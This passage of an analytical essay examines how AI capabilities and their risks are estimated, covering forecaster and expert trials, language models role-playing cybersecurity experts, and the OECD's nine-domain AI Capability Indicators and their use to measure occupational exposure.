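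The best evidence in their favour is the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on twelve questions with known answers. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. A random selection of 15 would be expected to include about three virologists.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. None of the differences Parry and colleagues tested between the groups' forecasts of the main result was statistically significant. They also repeatedly resampled the respondents to see how stable the ranking was. Superforecasters came out lowest, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists, and this order held in just over three quarters of the samples.

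The superforecasters had also been as late as the experts in predicting when AI would match the best virologists, and they had underestimated AI in mathematics. A general tendency to expect little change from new technology could explain why they did well when a trial found no effect and badly when test scores jumped. If so, this trial is not a reason to trust them more on biology. An organiser could still use them for the parts of a question that depend on base rates, such as how often beginners or criminals succeed without AI, because they did best on those.

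### Language models as substitute experts

Language models are an even cheaper substitute, and fatigue doesn't affect their answers after 50 estimates. Murray and colleagues had a model write profiles of cybersecurity experts, such as a specialist in simulated attacks who cares about what works in practice. They then had a model answer in the role of each of five experts. In each role, it analysed the puzzle, gave a range, checked for overconfidence and gave a final number. The researchers averaged the five answers.

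Their tests went fairly well. The model could tell hard puzzles from easy ones from their descriptions. It estimated a higher chance of success for attackers whose AI could solve harder puzzles, and its estimates changed sensibly when the organisers made the attacker more skilled or the defence stronger. Replacing Cybench with a second benchmark of similar skills changed the estimates of AI's effect by at most 3.6 percentage points.

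These tests mostly measure consistency, and consistent answers can still be wrong. The comparison with people is more informative, but the simulated experts closely matched only one of the two human groups. The human groups had no correct answer to go by, so agreeing with either would not have shown that the model was right.

The simulated experts also differed from people on the models that matter most for policy. They were much more doubtful that AI able to solve all of Cybench would help criminals, on the grounds that Cybench contains only competition puzzles. The results of the laboratory trial make that doubt reasonable. But replacing people with simulated experts would lower the estimated risk of the most capable systems, and there is no evidence yet that the lower estimate is more accurate.

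Counting them as five experts is also a problem because characters played by the same model share everything it has learned, including its mistakes. The spread between their answers is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the average is.

Some of this is easy to test in biology because results already exist. An organiser could take a language model whose training data ends before Hong and colleagues published their trial in February 2026, and ask it to predict the outcome as a virologist, a biosecurity expert and a superforecaster. If the simulated virologist expected 30% of untrained beginners to succeed without AI, as real virologists did, the imitation would be accurate but its estimate would not be useful.

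## Combining test results with judgement in the OECD capability indicators

SaferAI uses a test to measure what an AI system can do, then asks experts what the score implies about crime. The OECD started with expert ratings alone. By 2023 it had decided on a similar approach, relying much more on existing tests of AI and having experts select and interpret them.

### Why the OECD changed its method

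The arithmetic and occupational studies had shown that clear ratings are hard to get. Elliott, who manages the project, reports that the experts also doubted whether human tests were suitable for rating AI. Such tests measure differences that matter for decisions about people, such as who needs a reading course, but may miss those that matter for AI. For example, a numeracy test does not need to check separately whether someone can recognise a half-hidden bottle, because almost any adult can, but a vision system may lack that skill.

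The experts had also kept basing their ratings on direct measures, whose flaws they knew. The OECD had expected this, but had not planned to use the measures itself. It also had a practical reason to use them. Elliott estimates that only several hundred people worldwide could do the ratings, while AI researchers have produced potentially thousands of tests.

The OECD team still needed experts to decide which tests to trust, what each one leaves out, and how to combine them into a statement about a broad ability such as reading. The team found no common system for classifying the tests, and their quality varied. Researchers replace a test with a harder one once AI does well on it, which makes progress difficult to follow over many years. Where a test does compare AI with people, the sample is often small.

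### How the best source changes as AI improves

Elliott argues that the best source of information about whether AI can do a task depends on how close AI is to doing it. At first, the task is so far beyond AI that no one tests it, so experts are the only source, but they should mostly agree. In 2023, for example, it was clear without reading the latest papers that robots could not help a frail person get dressed.

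Once researchers start working on a task, they publish tests to track their progress. Experts then disagree about what AI can do, because some have missed the most recent results. Tests become the main source of evidence, and experts are needed to select them and explain their limits.

Eventually AI does the task so well that researchers lose interest in testing it. Few still publish results on whether a search engine can find pages containing a given word, for example. Elliott concludes that expert judgement is then the only source of evidence again, but that it is easy to use because the answer is well known.

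This sequence leaves out tasks that AI could do but nobody has tried to automate. In 2021, the experts thought the everyday numeracy questions were tasks of this kind. As in Elliott's first stage, there were no similar tests, but the experts disagreed sharply.

Elliott also overstates how much the last stage depends on judgement. Researchers may stop using an old test, but an organiser can still run it on a new model, as the OECD did with PISA questions from 2006. The result is worth checking because a high score doesn't prove that AI can do the work the test represents, as METR found with AI-written code.

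### Many results, or fast-changing results

The OECD claimed earlier that experts find AI easier to rate in established domains. Elliott's argument, in the same volume, suggests that they should find it hardest where research is most active. These ideas conflict for any field that has a long research record and is still advancing quickly.

They can be reconciled by separating how many results researchers have published from how fast those results are changing. Many published results give experts similar results to compare the question with, but fast change makes what experts remember out of date.

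Suppose an expert last caught up with a field *L* months ago, and AI's success rate on a task has risen by *v* points a month since then. If the expert reports the old success rate, the rating will be *v* × *L* points too low. For a panel of four experts who are 0, 3, 6 and 12 months behind, ratings will be 2.6 points too low on average, and up to 6 points too low, if AI improves by half a point a month. At five points a month, the average error rises to 26 points and the largest to 60. Faster progress therefore makes the panel less accurate and more divided, even if its members are no further behind.

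More test results don't remove this error, but they reduce the guesswork in applying a score from one test to a slightly different task. Real progress is also less steady than in the example, as Minerva's sudden jump on the MATH test showed.

The reading study is consistent with this explanation because Elliott's stages apply to a particular level of performance, not to a whole field. Language processing was advancing quickly in 2021, but AI could already find a fact in a short text, so progress on harder language tasks made little difference to the rating of an easy question. The experts agreed fairly well on the literacy questions overall and, as expected, agreed most on the easiest ones.

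A long research record should therefore help most with tasks that AI has been able to do for some time, and least with tasks that only the newest systems can do. This is still a hypothesis, because none of the OECD's studies varied the amount of research and the speed of progress separately.

### Nine domains and five levels

On 3 June 2025 the OECD released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators for comment. The indicators are a set of scales that combine direct measures with expert judgement. According to the OECD, more than 50 outside experts had helped to develop them over five years. Graesser and Forbus, who had rated AI on the adult tests in 2016 and 2021 under the earlier method, each helped to write one of the scales.

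Each scale has five levels, from problems that researchers solved long ago (level 1) to every aspect of the corresponding human ability (level 5). The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes a pattern much like Elliott's stages. At the lowest levels, AI is often faster and more accurate than people. Standard tests often exist for the middle levels. At the highest levels, experts made estimates even where they had no solid measurements.

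For each domain, the OECD looked for the highest level at which AI performed robustly and reliably. It finalised the ratings in November 2024. The table lists these ratings, from the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, with the main evidence the OECD reports for each scale.

| Domain | AI's level | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Leading tests for about 20 kinds of task |
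| Social interaction | 2 | Analysis of well-known systems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Five to ten AI tests per level, human tests, example systems |
| Creativity | 3 | Example systems |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three specialised tests and some general ones |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and ratings of 32 component skills |
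| Manipulation | 2 | 11 test tasks |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Published research, workshops and interviews |

Metacognition here means judging one's own knowledge and reasoning. Manipulation means handling objects, and robotic intelligence is the ability to combine perception, movement, language and problem solving to act independently.

AI received a 2 or a 3 in every domain, partly because of how the experts built the scales. They generally put what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what was still difficult for it at levels 4 and 5, so the ratings aren't independent evidence that AI was about halfway to human ability.

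### What the levels rested on

Language had by far the most evidence, with thousands of tests. Graham, Graesser and Ribeiro sampled half of the roughly 40 kinds of task into which researchers divide the field, such as translation and answering questions, and examined one or more major tests for each. Performance on a test often corresponded to one level of the scale, but that level can change when researchers make the test harder.

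Even so, the rating depended on judgement. The OECD reports that its experts placed language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models had many of the abilities described at level 3, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and could not keep learning while in use. They received a 3 because the OECD required only "most aspects" of a level. Its methods chapter sets a stricter standard, under which AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the capability up to that level. By that standard, the rating might have been 2.

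Elena Messina found 11 test tasks for manipulation. They covered parts of the lower levels, but no tests fully covered levels 4 or 5. Level 3 includes setting a table, level 4 unloading a dishwasher, and level 5 helping a person get dressed. The missing tests did little to weaken the rating of 2. If robots have trouble with fragile or oddly shaped objects in an untidy room, experts can tell they are below level 5 without testing whether they can dress people. The gap will matter more once robots improve, because experts will have no suitable scores for judging whether a new machine has reached level 4.

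Social interaction is a harder problem because researchers disagree more about how much a body matters than about whether a system has one. The scale has seven dimensions. Three describe the social setting: whether the system has a body, remembers past encounters and has an identity of its own. The other four are skills, such as reading social cues and responding to emotions. Few tests cover all seven, so Scassellati and 13 colleagues compared well-known systems with the descriptions of each level.

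Experts gave level 2 both to GPT-4o, which has a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, and to Sony's robot dog AIBO, which has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. When systems have such different strengths and weaknesses, their ratings depend on how experts combine the dimensions. Suppose a system is at level 4 on three dimensions, level 2 on one and level 1 on three. Its average is 2.4 and its median is 2, but its weakest dimensions are at level 1. Better tests would measure each dimension more accurately, but experts would still have to decide how to weigh them. Everyday impressions are no substitute, because people tend to think AI systems are socially responsive even when they are not.

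The vision rating combined several weak sources of evidence. Fisher, Cohn and Lochhead examined 120 computer vision applications, chosen from more than 600 because they worked fairly reliably. Half performed at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. The researchers also rated 32 component skills using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. Both approaches pointed to level 3 as the highest level with robust performance. ChatGPT had probably learned from much of the same literature, so its answers are not fully independent evidence.

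Creativity has no comprehensive test, and the experts' claim that language models could not produce anything substantially distinct from existing human knowledge now looks wrong. They reasoned that the models rely on probabilities and human-made training data. Less than two years later, OpenAI's AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a code that Moshkovitz considered completely new. The experts may have been right about the models of 2024, but they treated a weakness of those models as a limit of language models in general.

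### What the peer review found

Twenty-five researchers in AI, psychology and education reviewed the indicators in late 2024. Some assessed the whole framework and others the scales in their own fields. According to the OECD, the review found that the scales leave out some capabilities, overlap in others, and do not properly account for groups of AI systems working together. There was also no established process for keeping the ratings current.

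The scales also compare AI with different groups of people. At level 5 in creativity, AI must match world-class creators, while the general population's creativity appears at level 4. At level 5 in vision, AI only needs to see as well as a human. A rating of 3 in both domains therefore doesn't mean that AI is equally close to an ordinary person in each.

The scales also differ in how they treat language models' tendency to make up facts. The OECD points out that this problem disappears only at level 5 of the knowledge scale, while critical evaluation of knowledge, which should help to prevent it, appears at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The specialists who wrote these scales apparently disagreed about how hard the problem would be to fix. The OECD also accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings. It says that a later technical volume addresses initial feedback from computer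 scientists and policy makers, and adds a draft scale for consciousness.

### Have the ratings been updated?

The November 2024 cut-off came just as AI companies were introducing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The experts considered an early version of OpenAI's o1 but found it too unreliable to justify changing the problem-solving rating. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* left the more advanced o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for the next edition, promised for early 2026.

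That edition does not seem to have appeared on time. In June 2026, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project page presented a new measure of occupational exposure but no updated ratings.

The problem-solving rating is the one that most clearly needs updating. In 2024, the experts placed language models at only level 1 for the kinds of problems they could handle, even though the models could read problems written in everyday language. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics and now get nearly full marks in written school mathematics, so a ministry using the old rating would badly underestimate AI's ability in mathematics. These results don't put AI systems at level 4 or 5, which also require recognising and solving problems in complex social situations.

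The OECD also planned a standing expert survey, modelled on the University of Chicago's survey of economists, for abilities that public tests don't cover. It intended to recruit a panel in 2025 and, from 2026, ask the members every month about key statements on AI's capabilities. The project page did not mention the survey in June 2026.

Monthly questions could keep ratings from becoming so outdated, and a few statements would take experts much less time than a whole test. But the OECD also wants the survey to give early warning when researchers begin to make progress on something previously too hard. By Elliott's reasoning, most of the panel will not have heard of such work. If only two of 40 experts know about a new robot, a majority vote will show no change. The OECD would need to publish the minority's reasons as well as the vote, and ask specialists to check those reasons.

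Tests for the neglected levels will take longer. The OECD planned a workshop in 2026 to choose where to create them and expected to begin development in 2027. Meanwhile, it runs an online repository where researchers can submit existing tests for any of the nine scales.

### From capability levels to jobs

The OECD (2026) used the indicators to measure each occupation's exposure to AI by comparing AI's level in each domain with the level the occupation requires. The smaller the total gap, the more exposed the occupation. Digital Watch reports that office and administrative support has the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales.

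The OECD says the measure does not predict job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and whether employers adopt AI. The total gap can mislead even as a measure of what is technically possible. A kitchen job may have a small total gap because it demands little in most domains, yet AI can't do it if robots can't handle the food. The OECD's second occupational survey had the same weakness.

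The total also doesn't show which kind of AI is involved. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* notes that a data entry clerk and a warehouse worker may both count as highly exposed, but to quite different technologies. The evidence behind the two results also differs, because the clerk's depends more on language and the warehouse worker's more on physical manipulation, which has far fewer tests.

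Any error in a capability level affects many occupations. If AI's language level should have been 4 instead of 3, the measure overstates the gap for every job that requires level 4 or above. The OECD intends the measure to help assess the effects of AI over the next five to ten years, and its summary refers to "current AI systems" without giving a date. If the measure used the published ratings, those systems were about a year and a half old when it came out.
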